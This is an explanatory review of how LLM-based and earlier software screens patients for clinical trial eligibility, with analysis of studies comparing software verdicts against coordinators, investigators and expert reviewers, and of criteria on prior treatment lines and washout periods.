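# Where automated trial eligibility screening diverges from investigator judgement

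## How trial eligibility is decided by people and by software

A clinical trial tests a treatment on a defined group of people. The protocol, the document that fixes how the trial runs, lists inclusion criteria, which a patient has to meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which keeps a patient out. Hospital staff check each candidate against these criteria, mostly by reading medical records. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) puts this work at about 20 minutes per patient at one Texas centre. Some hospitals now use software for part of the reading, increasingly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions about a document. The software and the staff sometimes reach different verdicts, and what a difference means depends on who made the human judgement, at which stage, and with what information.

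### One patient, from prescreening to confirmation

In an invented example, a 62-year-old man has pancreatic cancer that has grown despite chemotherapy, and he takes an antifungal drug for a chronic infection. A hospital is running an early trial of a new cancer drug. The protocol requires one earlier line of therapy (one course of treatment in a numbered sequence) and a four-week washout period, the minimum time between the last dose of the earlier drug and the start of trial treatment. It also restricts concurrent medication, meaning any drug the patient takes at assessment or during the trial. It forbids antifungals that slow the liver's breakdown of the new drug.

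The first step is prescreening, a review of existing records before the patient has consented to anything or had any trial-specific test. For *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some* (2024), La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues interviewed 25 people in France who work on cancer trials or on recruitment for them. Clinicians there start with a short list of criteria that includes general fitness, major other illnesses, blood results, the site and spread of the tumour, and previous cancer treatment. A man taking an antifungal can pass this step because the drug is not on the short list, so nobody has looked for it yet.

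The next step is a full chart review against every criterion in the protocol, which is when the antifungal is found. One oncologist in the interviews estimated that a trial has about 60 criteria. A research coordinator, the staff member who reviews records and prepares eligibility decisions, usually does this review with help from the investigator, the clinician responsible for the trial at that site. (French hospitals call the coordinator a clinical research assistant.)

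Suppose his doctors can replace it. Someone explains the trial to him, and if he agrees, he signs a consent form. Only after that does he have the tests that the trial requires. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) lists physical examination, blood tests of organ function and scans, and cites earlier studies in which about 25% of the patients who reached this stage turned out not to qualify. The last step is eligibility confirmation, the decision that he meets every criterion.

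Trials differ in how much eligibility checking they do before consent. In AVURT, the pilot trial reported in *Aspirin versus placebo for the treatment of venous leg ulcers*, research nurses prescreened on only three criteria: aspirin use, wound size, and the duration or history of the ulcer. Patients then had at least 24 hours to consider taking part. The full check came after consent, and a doctor confirmed eligibility and signed the prescription. The French teams did their full chart review before they offered patients the trial. Checks before consent can therefore cover three criteria in one trial and sixty in another, so a claim that software prescreens well means little without the number of criteria it checked.

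### Coordinator, investigator, sponsor

Coordinators do much of the daily work, although *Navigating the challenges of clinical trial professionals in the healthcare sector* notes that Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials, does not define their role. They work under the investigator's direction, screen patients and maintain the source documents. In the cancer clinics described in *Cancer Patients who Declined a Clinical Trial*, the physician presents the trial alongside standard treatment and the coordinator goes through the consent form in depth. Coordinators also find candidates whom clinicians forget. One French coordinator rereads the lists from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss each patient's treatment, and reported finding more than half of the candidates for some studies that way.

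The investigator decides whether a patient is eligible for a trial. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current text of the standard, allows investigators to delegate tasks but leaves them ultimately responsible. It also makes them responsible for the timely review of outside data that bear on eligibility, such as central laboratory results and other institutions' records. For the man with pancreatic cancer, another hospital's records may be the only ones that show the date of his last chemotherapy dose.

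The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial as a whole, designs the trial and sets its criteria but does not pick patients. Under the same guideline, it keeps medical staff available to answer trial-specific questions, and its monitors verify that the investigator enrols only eligible people. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a treatment counts as a separate line of therapy can ask the sponsor's physician.

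Some human decisions along this path are based on something other than eligibility. La Rosa and colleagues heard of "compassionate" inclusions, in which a clinician sends a patient forward while expecting the next stage to reject them, because fitness is partly a matter of impression and a flat refusal is hard to justify. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates eligibility from recommendation, since a clinician may pass over a trial for which the patient qualifies because it offers little over standard care or conflicts with the treatment plan. When software labels such a patient eligible, the label does not contradict the clinician's judgement on any criterion.

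### The rule that combines the criteria

Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of LLM-based recruitment, write the rule formally. In slightly simpler notation, let I be the set of inclusion criteria, X the set of exclusion criteria, and m(c) a function that is true when the patient meets criterion c. Then:

eligible ⇔ m(c) is true for every c in I, and m(c) is false for every c in X

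One exclusion criterion met, or one inclusion criterion unmet, rules the patient out, however well he fits the rest.

Under this rule, labelling errors are more likely to exclude a patient who qualifies than to include one who doesn't. Suppose software labels each of 60 criteria correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It will pass a patient who qualifies only if all 60 labels are right, which has a probability of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The other 45% of qualifying patients are wrongly rejected, or falsely excluded. A false inclusion, where the software passes someone who does not qualify, is much less likely for a patient who fails five criteria, because the software would have to get all five wrong. The patients most likely to be falsely included are those who fail exactly one criterion, like the man with his antifungal. Real errors cluster, so the 55% is only illustrative, but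 the imbalance holds wherever software applies the rule strictly.

The screening system that Syed and colleagues tested computes a total score for each patient and passes anyone who scores at least 2. It rejected two eligible patients who scored about 1.7.

The rule also requires a yes or no answer for every criterion, but records often don't provide one. Kern cites studies in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified because their data were too incomplete or ambiguous. The rule can be extended to allow a third answer, "unknown". One disqualifying answer still rules a patient out, even if other answers are unknown, and a patient qualifies only once every answer is known and none is disqualifying. Everyone else's eligibility stays undecided until someone finds the missing information.

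### How the software gets from a record to a verdict

Automated screening uses software to assess from a patient's record whether they meet a trial's criteria. Some tools search a hospital's patients for matches to one trial, while others search a list of trials for matches to one patient. Both kinds have to classify the patient against each criterion, and most do this with some mixture of database queries, text extraction and language models.

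Database queries are the oldest of these methods. Hospital records hold some facts in fixed fields (age, diagnosis codes, laboratory values, prescriptions), so a query can list every adult with a given diagnosis and a creatinine below a limit. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of five trials in which queries plus simple string matching saved 165 to 1,329 hours of review. Programmers traditionally wrote the queries in advance. In *EC2Seq2Sql*, one language model puts the criteria into a structured form and another, GPT-4, turns that form into SQL, the standard database language.

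Queries search only fixed fields, but a large share of eligibility information is in free-text notes, as *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* points out. A query would probably find the man's antifungal prescription, but it might miss whether his tumour grew during chemotherapy or some months after it, because that is more likely to be in a letter.

Text extraction turns such letters into fields. Older tools matched strings or used classifiers trained for a particular trial, so developers had to start again for the next one. Kern's system, TrialTriage, uses a language model to extract seven values from a short narrative (tumour type, age, fitness and four blood results), and fixed rules then sort the case into eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If a case is ambiguous, the system emails the investigator and runs the reply through the same rules. TrialTriage matched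 the answer key, which Kern had checked, in all 90 test cases. But the patients were synthetic, each described in two or three sentences, and the key and the rules came from the same seven criteria, none of which concerns earlier treatment or other drugs. Kern presents the result as proof of concept, which seems right.

Newer systems use a language model for the criterion-level judgement, the verdict on one criterion. A patient's record may contain years of notes, so the software first cuts it into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. It converts the criterion in the same way and fetches the nearest passages. The model then receives the criterion, those passages and an instruction, and returns a label, often with a reason and the supporting text. The system uses a rule or a score to combine the labels into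 a patient-level verdict. RECTIFIER, which its developers evaluated on a heart failure trial, works this way and answers yes or no to each criterion. If the software doesn't fetch the sentence about the antifungal, the model labels the criterion without it.

The labels available to the model also affect the result. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) allows only "met" or "not met", so the model must choose one even when the record lacks the information. If it chooses "not met", a record that omits earlier chemotherapy makes the man ineligible because he fails an inclusion criterion, but a record that omits his antifungal leaves him eligible because the exclusion criterion isn't met. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) uses three labels: the condition holds, it does not hold, or necessary information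 is missing or unresolved. Its prompt also tells the model not to infer overall eligibility. TrialGPT 2.0, built by Fang and colleagues, lists supporting evidence, possible incompatibilities and missing information separately for each trial, then ranks the trials for a clinician, who makes the decision.

All of the French interviewees wanted a similar division of labour, with automated prescreening and a manual final review.

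### Measuring agreement

Researchers score the software against a reference standard, the judgement that a study treats as correct. Usually two reviewers read each record and a third settles their disagreements. Often none of them is the investigator who would enrol the patient. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, reviewed the field in August 2026 and found that researchers had tested eligibility software mainly on past records or in simulated screening, and seldom in a live trial.

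The counts below are invented. Software has screened 200 patients, of whom 20 are eligible by the reference standard.

| | Eligible by reference standard | Not eligible by reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes | 16 | 9 (false inclusions) | 25 |
| Software rejects | 4 (false exclusions) | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients whom the software passes, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients whom it rejects, here 171 of 180, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of passed patients who are eligible, here 16 of 25, or 64%. It affects a coordinator's workload directly, because it determines how many of the charts on the list belong to ineligible patients. It also depends heavily on how common eligible patients are. With the same sensitivity and specificity but 100 eligible patients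 among the 200, the software would pass 80 eligible and 5 ineligible patients, and the positive predictive value would rise to 94%.

Raw agreement in the table is 187 of 200, or 93.5%. That sounds better than it is, because software that rejected everybody would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of passing patients:

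κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is (25 × 20 + 175 × 180) / 200² = 0.80, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The software that rejects everybody has a kappa of 0.

In Syed and colleagues' study of 149 patients, the software made 9 correct inclusions, 3 false inclusions, 2 false exclusions and 135 correct rejections, for a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 75%. These counts give a kappa of 0.76. With only 11 eligible patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%. To determine eligibility, two of three informatics reviewers read each record, and the trial's principal investigator settled disputes. A study coordinator who screened 55 of these patients by hand, including all 11 eligible ones, found 4 of the 11. Comparing the software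 with the coordinator instead of the investigator's panel would therefore have given very different results.

In figures for single criteria, "positive" means that the patient meets the criterion, which for an exclusion criterion is a reason for rejection. A missed positive on the antifungal criterion therefore becomes a false inclusion at patient level. Criterion-level figures also tend to look better than figures for whole trials. Ghosh and colleagues cite a model for six stroke trials with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.91 on criteria and 0.81 on whole trials, a drop one would expect from the combination rule.

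### Three things called disagreement

The software sometimes misreads the record. In Texas, it wrongly included two patients with Lewy body disease as having psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and a third with a recent cardiac exacerbation, which the protocol excluded on safety grounds. Syed and colleagues see these cases as a sign of inconsistently worded criteria. For the Lewy body patients, a misread diagnosis seems the simpler explanation, and a better model might well avoid that error.

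In other cases, people and software see different information. In *Clinical researchers' insights on key data for eligibility screening in clinical studies*, Idnay, Gordon and colleagues (2024) aimed to survey 150 coordinators and other research staff about what they look for in medical records, in questions to patients or caregivers, and in discussions with others. Software usually gets only the records, and often only some of them. In Texas it had progress notes, whereas the investigator who settled disputes had treated all 149 patients. Suppose the man with pancreatic cancer stopped his antifungal last week and told the coordinator by telephone. The software would reject him because of his prescription list and the coordinator would pass him, though neither had misread anything. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three language models were deliberately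 given the same tumour board reports and instructions as the medical oncologists who set the reference standard. This makes the study a better test of how well the models read, but an oncologist in clinic could also have questioned the patient.

Investigators and software can agree on every fact about a patient but read the protocol differently. People also differ from one another in how they read it. *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling for Scalable Patient-Trial Matching* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.54 between two medical experts who labelled 13 criteria in a public test set of 288 patients with diabetes. Some of that disagreement may come from reading mistakes, but the wording also leaves plenty of room for interpretation. One criterion covers complications that result from uncontrolled diabetes or are "strongly correlated with" it, and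 another refers to recommended limits on alcohol without stating them.

Kern had the same problem with a single term. The fixed rules in TrialTriage accepted only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", but many of the synthetic cases from one model used "pancreatic cancer". The results for more than half of that model's cases did not match the answer key until Kern made the two terms equivalent. Kern treats them as synonyms, but pathologists also count neuroendocrine tumours of the pancreas as pancreatic cancers, so a sponsor might well want the narrower term. Only the sponsor can settle this, and if a study's reviewers guess, they will score the software against their guess.

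## Comparisons with expert chart review

Studies comparing software with expert chart review differ most in what the experts could see. Some experts read exactly the same text as the software, while others knew the patients or could open the rest of the chart.

### Oncologists and models with the same report

*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* describes PANCR-AI, a French study in which the AI and the expert reviewers worked from the same text. The researchers found 141 patients in the database of a cancer centre in Nancy, all discussed at its tumour board between 2018 and 2023. They excluded 46 who had no usable pre-treatment report and 10 with neuroendocrine tumours. The remaining 85 had newly diagnosed adenocarcinoma that had spread or that surgeons could not remove. The researchers paired each patient with every pancreatic cancer trial open at the time,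 which gave 341 patient-trial pairs across 12 trials.

Two medical oncologists who had not treated the patients independently judged every criterion from the tumour board report, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 180 patient-trial pairs eligible and 161 ineligible. The review took 44.7 hours, or about eight minutes per pair. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3, a small model, then received the same reports and instructions.

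| Model | False exclusions (of 180) | False inclusions (of 161) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 29 | 13 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 12 | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 14 | 12 | 92.2% | 92.6% |

The published table has the two error columns reversed, which must be a mistake, because only the assignment above gives the published sensitivities and specificities.

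GPT-4.5 and Claude wrongly rejected more than twice as many pairs as they wrongly passed, even though the study required both people and models to treat a patient as passing any criterion the report did not settle. The combination rule probably explains most of the imbalance. Each pair had about 15 criteria on average, after the researchers removed those on matters such as life expectancy and contraception, which the reports did not cover. With 15 criteria, independent errors on just over 1% of them are enough to reject 16% of eligible patients, which is GPT-4.5's rate.

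The small model's lead was surprising but statistically significant. The researchers attributed it to Mistral's training on French text, which is plausible for French reports, but it runs against most of the literature. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) found that GPT-4 consistently beat open models wherever a study compared them directly, even open models with extra training for the task. The lead in Nancy amounts to about 15 pairs at one hospital, and many of the pairs share a patient, so it would be a mistake to choose a model based on it.

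### Long criteria and hard topics

The Nancy researchers also tested which features of a criterion predicted disagreement between the model and the oncologists. Disagreement was more frequent for longer criteria, whether length was measured in words or characters, and both associations held in a multivariable regression. No other characteristic, including the type of criterion (clinical, pathological, demographic and so on), was significantly associated with disagreement.

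This counts against the claim that some clinical topics are inherently harder for software than others. A long criterion usually contains several conditions. For example, a trial might exclude patients who took a cancer drug within the past four weeks, or within five half-lives if that is shorter, unless the drug was hormone treatment at a stable dose. The reader has to find the last drug, date it, look up its half-life, compare two intervals and check an exception, and can go wrong at each step. If criteria about earlier treatment cause more trouble than criteria about age, part of the reason may be that they are longer and contain more conditions. Splitting them into shorter criteria might then help, but the study did not test this.

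I would not push the argument far, though, and the reasons lie in the data.

The 12 trials contributed only about 180 criteria, and with so few errors on each, a real difference between topics could easily be missed. The reports also predate the patients' first treatment for pancreatic cancer, so questions about earlier lines of therapy or washout periods had the same easy answer for nearly everyone. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how models handle a long treatment history. The models did have trouble recognising relevant past medical events and recent conditions that had since resolved. This looks like difficulty with a topic, which the study's categories may have been too broad to detect. Long criteria may also be harder for oncologists, in which case some of the extra disagreements are human errors.

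A larger data set gives a similar result. Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, evaluated a tool made by their company, Inato. It feeds images of record pages, including tables and handwriting, to o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Staff at 30 American sites used it on 485 patients and 36 trials, and their answers matched the software's on 87% of 7,021 criterion-level judgements. Accuracy varied little by topic, ranging from 84% to 89% apart from a miscellaneous category at 97%. It was 86% for criteria on earlier or concurrent treatment. But only seven of the judgements came from cancer trials, so the tool hardly ever had to count lines of cancer therapy. Neither study has tested that kind of criterion, for which the claim about hard topics is most plausible.

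### A coordinator and the software on the same patients

At UT Health San Antonio, Syed and colleagues compared their software with both a panel and a working coordinator. They had adapted TrialGPT, the forerunner of Fang and colleagues' system, to run on Mistral 7B Instruct inside the hospital, so that no patient data left the hospital. The software processed notes from 308 visits by 149 patients for a single trial in psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease.

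The investigator who settled the panel's disputes was also treating these patients, so the reference standard is unusually close to the judgement that determines eligibility in a real trial. Where his own knowledge of a patient decided a case, the software may have been marked wrong for missing a fact that was not in the notes it was given. He ruled only on disputed cases, so if two reviewers agreed on a wrong reading of the notes, he had no chance to correct it.

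For the comparison with the coordinator, the researchers used 55 of the 149 patients.

| | Eligible patients found (of 11) | False inclusions (of 44) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | 3 | 81.8% | 93.2% |
| Coordinator | 4 | 1 | 36.4% | 97.7% |

They chose these 55 patients by the software's own scores, taking everyone who scored between 1 and 3, where 2 was the passing score. The researchers wanted to imitate normal practice, in which a coordinator starts from a list already narrowed by a database query. But this method would have excluded any eligible patient whom the software scored below 1, even if the coordinator would have spotted that person. All 11 eligible patients were in the subset, so the selection did not inflate the software's sensitivity in this sample, although in another it could hide the worst misses.

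The coordinator found four of the 11 eligible patients when reviewing a shortlist, and might have done better or worse searching all 149 charts. The result also comes from one person on one trial. Even if the software found all four of the coordinator's patients among its nine, the arrangement most favourable to the software, an exact test on the five patients that only the software found gives a p-value of about 0.06. Syed and colleagues suggest that reviewers short of time tend to exclude borderline cases, which fits the coordinator's single false inclusion. The result does show that a competent person can miss most of the eligible patients on a list.

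### How far human reviewers agree

*Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening* (Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues, 2021) tested Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, an IBM product that predates today's language models and combined trained text extraction with medical logic. The study included 318 people with breast cancer at the Mayo Clinic and reduced four trials to four attributes: whether the cancer had spread, whether treatment came before or after surgery, the tumour's HER2 status, and its hormone receptor status. Nurses who abstract records for research set the reference standard. For 201 patients whose data nobody had corrected beforehand, Watson had a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 89%.

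Two research coordinators then repeated the nurses' review for 38 of the patients. Their kappas with the original review were 0.60 and 0.77. The review covered only four facts that a breast cancer chart nearly always contains, with no lines of therapy to count or drug interactions to look up.

Breast cancer experts who knew the software reviewed all 36 disagreements between Watson and the nurses, across the 201 patients and another 117 whose data people had checked. They attributed 9 to human screening errors, 12 to faulty extraction by Watson, and the rest to gaps in the records, cases that Watson did not support, and the design of the study. Some of the human errors were oversights, such as marking HER2 status as unknown when the result was in the chart. Watson misclassified "T3" as a bone metastasis. One disagreement was not clearly an error by either side. Watson classified a weakly positive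 hormone receptor result as positive, but clinicians sometimes treat such a tumour as negative because of how it behaves.

Among the 201 unchecked patients, 7 of the 25 disagreements between Watson and the nurses were human errors. Crediting Watson with those 7 would raise its accuracy from 87.6% to about 91%. This correction can only raise Watson's accuracy, because the experts did not review cases where Watson and the nurses agreed. If both had missed the same late change in receptor status, the case would still count as correct.

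The Mayo paper has the same kind of error as the one from Nancy. It lists 7 false positives and 18 false negatives for the unchecked group, but the published sensitivity and specificity together fit only the reverse, 18 false positives and 7 false negatives. Because such a swap changes the direction in which a system appears to err, it is safer to recalculate the counts from the rates before quoting them.

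The oncologists in PANCR-AI agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement was easier for them because they read a short, structured report instead of a whole chart and had a rule for handling missing information. The kappa is a little puzzling, though, because the third oncologist had to settle only seven cases, and seven disagreements among 341 pairs would give a kappa of about 0.96. The 0.83 may refer to single criteria, but seven disagreements among some 5,000 criterion judgements would be an even smaller proportion. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so these values can't be used to rank the three groups of reviewers. The disagreement within the groups still makes it hard to treat any one reviewer's judgements as the truth.

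### Reviewers who had seen the software's answer

The most recent comparison, by Fang and colleagues in September 2026, includes a direct test of clinicians against TrialGPT 2.0. The test paired 100 referral notes from the National Cancer Institute with nine trials, few enough for clinicians to judge all 900 pairs. In four other groups of patients, clinicians reviewed only trials that the software had highly recommended, so they could not find suitable trials that it had scored too low.

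One clinician labelled the 900 pairs without any software output. Two more then labelled the same pairs, each seeing the software's assessment for only half of the patients. The possible labels were eligible, ineligible for now, and definitely ineligible. If all three clinicians agreed, their label became the reference, and otherwise a fourth clinician decided.

Running on GPT-4.1, the software alone matched the reference on 89.0% of pairs. The clinicians matched it on 94.2% without the software and 94.0% with it. Labelling every pair definitely ineligible would have scored 80%. The five-point gap overstates the clinicians' advantage because their own labels went into the reference, so whenever the three readers agreed, each was correct by definition. The software's labels did not go into the reference, though its assessment could influence the label of the clinician who read it. A fairer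 test would compare the software and each unassisted clinician with the blinded reader alone.

The software and the clinicians also differed in the kind of error they made. Clinicians without the software called 14 definitely ineligible pairs eligible, compared with 8 for the software alone and 1 for clinicians who used it. Including mistakes in the opposite direction, the number of complete reversals was 16, 11 and 5, so clinicians working alone did somewhat worse than the software even though the reference included their own votes. The software's rate of agreement was lowest in the middle category, where it matched the reference on only 27 of 59 pairs. Eligibility in this category could change with more information or a change in the patient's condition, and three trained readers could easily disagree about it.

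GPT-4.1 was already dated when the preprint appeared. Fang and colleagues report a similar overall pattern in supplementary analyses with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than any system tested in Nancy, in San Antonio or by Inato. Better models should make fewer simple reading errors, but the main results in this literature come from systems at least a generation old. There is no good way to estimate how much of the remaining disagreement a current model would remove.

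The Inato figures depend even more on reviewers who had seen the software's answer. The tool showed the reviewer its verdict on a criterion, with a reason and quotations from the record, and the reviewer confirmed or corrected the verdict. Each site had one reviewer, usually its director or a study coordinator; only one of the 30 gave principal investigator as their main role. Where a reviewer had judged only the patient as a whole, Callies and colleagues used rules to infer the labels for some criteria.

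The resulting agreement is very lopsided. When the software marked a patient as meeting an inclusion criterion or clear of an exclusion criterion, the final label agreed essentially every time, a precision of 1.00. When it marked an exclusion criterion as applying, the label agreed only 59% of the time. Callies and colleagues think that staff hesitate to rule a patient out without looking further, which seems right but incomplete. Independent reviewers do not produce perfect agreement on more than 2,000 favourable verdicts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a software output that one's own review would have corrected, could produce it, and so could the rules for inferring labels. The precision of 1.00 is therefore not good evidence that false inclusions are rare.

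The overall accuracy of 87% is also partly due to the "unknown" labels, which made up more than a quarter of the total and on which software and staff almost always agreed. On the 5,022 judgements with a definite label, accuracy works out at about 82%. Callies and colleagues tried to combine the criterion-level answers into a verdict on the patient, but none of their methods gave an acceptable balance of errors. The same system reached 93% accuracy on the public diabetes records, which two experts had labelled in advance without the tool. Callies and colleagues attribute the lower figure at the sites to records that lacked the necessary information.

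### Pooled figures

Averaging across studies does not solve these problems. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published between January 2018 and June 2024, 20 of which were about screening patients directly. For screening, pooled sensitivity was 0.91 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.84 to 0.95). Pooled specificity was 0.74, but its interval of 0.33 to 0.94 is consistent with passing anywhere from 6% to 67% of ineligible patients. In a separate group of studies on finding cohorts of possible participants, pooled sensitivity was only 0.70.

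The studies behind these averages differ widely. Some used language models, others used logistic regression on coded data, and one predicted the progression of knee osteoarthritis. More than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Yin and colleagues also found signs that small studies with good results were more likely to be published.

The pooled accuracy for screening is 0.95, which cannot belong with the other two figures. In any one study, accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

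accuracy = (share eligible × sensitivity) + (share ineligible × specificity)

When calculated from the same data, accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, which here are 0.91 and 0.74. The pooled accuracy is higher than 0.91 because studies reported different measures, so each average comes from a different set of studies. Only 40% of the screening papers reported sensitivity. The 0.91 is a fair description of what those papers tended to find, but it is no basis for predicting how a given tool will perform on a given trial.

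Morrison and colleagues reviewed only studies of language models, 31 in all, and did not pool the results because the data and measures varied too much. About half of the studies used synthetic or public de-identified records instead of data from a hospital's own patients. Public datasets carry a further risk because a model may have been trained on the records, or even the answers. Only two studies used data from randomised trials that were still running.

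### What an imperfect reference standard does to the score

The people who set the reference standards had very different material in front of them.

| Study | Software | Who set the reference standard | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANCR-AI | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral-7B | Two oncologists, with a third for disputes | The same report as the models |
| Syed and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Two of three informatics reviewers, with the treating investigator for disputes | Patient records, plus the investigator's own knowledge |
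| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Three clinicians, with a fourth for disputes | Referral notes, plus the software's output for one of the three |
| Callies and colleagues | o1 | One staff member per site | The software's answer, its reason and the record |
| Haddad and colleagues | IBM Watson | Nurse abstractors | The patient's chart |

An Australian lung cancer study of the same IBM technology, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence clinical trial matching system*, went further than any of these in giving clinicians the same information as the software. Its two clinicians judged eligibility from the patient attributes entered into the system, not from the full medical record. This isolates the matching step, but if an attribute was missing or wrong, the clinicians and the software would make the same error, which would count as agreement. PANCR-AI has a milder version of this problem,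 because a tumour board report may leave out an old blood clot that the full chart records.

Mistakes that the software shares with the reviewers raise its measured accuracy, whereas mistakes made only by the reviewers lower it, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that 20 of 200 patients are eligible and that a program judges all 200 correctly. The panel recognises 18 of the 20 eligible patients and wrongly accepts 9 of the 180 ineligible ones, an error rate of 5%. The panel therefore lists 27 patients as eligible, and the program accepts only 18 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. The numbers are invented, but individual reviewers at Mayo and in San Antonio did worse than this panel.

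A sensitivity in the 80s could therefore mean that a program misses one eligible patient in six, or that it performs better than that but was scored against a panel that made mistakes. A comparison is more reliable when a person and the software are scored against the same reference and neither contributed to it. The San Antonio study, which had 11 eligible patients, came closest to this.

Even a faultless expert panel would answer a narrower question than the investigator does. In the Nancy study, 30 of the 85 patients had entered a trial, but the study compared the models with oncologists who read the reports afterwards, rather than with the decisions of the investigators who enrolled those 30. Fang and colleagues did not follow their patients to formal screening or enrolment. These studies measure agreement about what a record implies at prescreening, before anyone has examined the patient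 for the trial or asked about recent medicines.

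## Criteria on prior treatment

The comparisons with chart review barely tested treatment history, though many cancer protocols limit the number of earlier lines of therapy, require or forbid particular drugs, and set a washout period. To apply these criteria, a reviewer has to work out which drugs the patient received, in what order and for what purpose, why each was stopped, and when the last dose was given.

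Drug names and many of the dates are in the prescribing system. It is harder to find out why a drug was given and why it was stopped, and both can change the number of lines of treatment. Adjuvant chemotherapy, given after surgery to prevent a relapse, often doesn't count as a line of treatment for advanced cancer, although the same drugs would count if taken after a relapse. If a doctor replaces a drug because of side effects, the line may continue, but replacing it after the tumour has grown usually starts a new one.

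### A patient with two lines or three

In an invented example, a woman had surgery for colon cancer and then adjuvant chemotherapy, which ended on 1 March 2025. The cancer returned on 15 July, and she then received two more regimens. A trial accepts patients with at most two earlier lines of treatment, and its protocol counts adjuvant treatment as a line if the cancer returns within six months of the end of that treatment. Such an early relapse suggests that the drugs were not working. Her cancer returned after about four and a half months, so the adjuvant course counts, and with three lines she cannot enter the trial. Without that clause, she would have had two lines and would meet the criterion.

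Software could identify every drug correctly and still get this wrong. Suppose the adjuvant course began on 16 September 2024. If the software measures the six months from that date instead of the end date, it gets ten months, does not count the course and marks her as eligible. A small error in the relapse date would not change the result, because the six months ran until 1 September.

The protocol also requires a 28-day washout. A first dose on 4 May 2026 would come only 24 days after her last dose, so she would not meet the criterion until 8 May. Waiting four days would fix this problem, but not the line count. A coordinator who opened her record on 20 April would probably note the earliest possible start date and continue screening her. Software that compared her last dose with the date of the search would reject her, even though it and the coordinator both had the correct date for that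 dose.

Calculating a washout period requires the exact date of the last dose. If a letter says only that treatment ended in April 2026, a 28-day washout could end anywhere from 29 April to 28 May. Tablets also complicate the calculation because patients take them at home. Suppose a patient's last prescription was a 14-day supply of capecitabine, prescribed and started on 28 March. She would have taken the last tablet on 10 April, but software that used the prescription date would end the washout on 25 April, 13 days too early.

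### Published rules for counting lines

Researchers who study cancer treatment in databases also have to count lines of therapy, and their methods differ. *Identifying the Initiation of a New Line of Therapy* (Onasanya, Mahmoudpour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of lung, breast and colorectal cancer. Most of the algorithms looked for a patient's first diagnosis code for metastatic disease and treated the next cancer drug as the start of a new line. Some also started a new line after a gap in treatment, with thresholds of 60, 90, 120 or 180 days. If the woman with colon cancer had paused a regimen for 70 days and resumed the same drugs, the 60-day threshold would add a line and the others would not.

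Only three of the 25 studies validated their algorithms. Onasanya and colleagues also point out that routine data do not explicitly record whether treatment aims to cure the disease or to control it at an advanced stage. The algorithms use the date of the metastatic diagnosis instead.

The substitute would fail in the invented case. *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival*, a study of metastatic breast cancer, counted only drug orders that first appeared after the diagnosis of metastasis. A similar rule for colon cancer would exclude the woman's adjuvant course, however soon she relapsed, and so count two lines of treatment and find her eligible. Read literally, the rule would also exclude any drug her doctors used both before and after the relapse.

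These rules may be sensible for the research they come from, but a trial protocol has its own rule. A screening tool with a built-in counting rule will disagree with the investigator wherever that rule differs from the protocol's. This disagreement would look like a reading error in the results, but improving the model's reading comprehension would not remove it.

### Earlier radiotherapy at UT Southwestern

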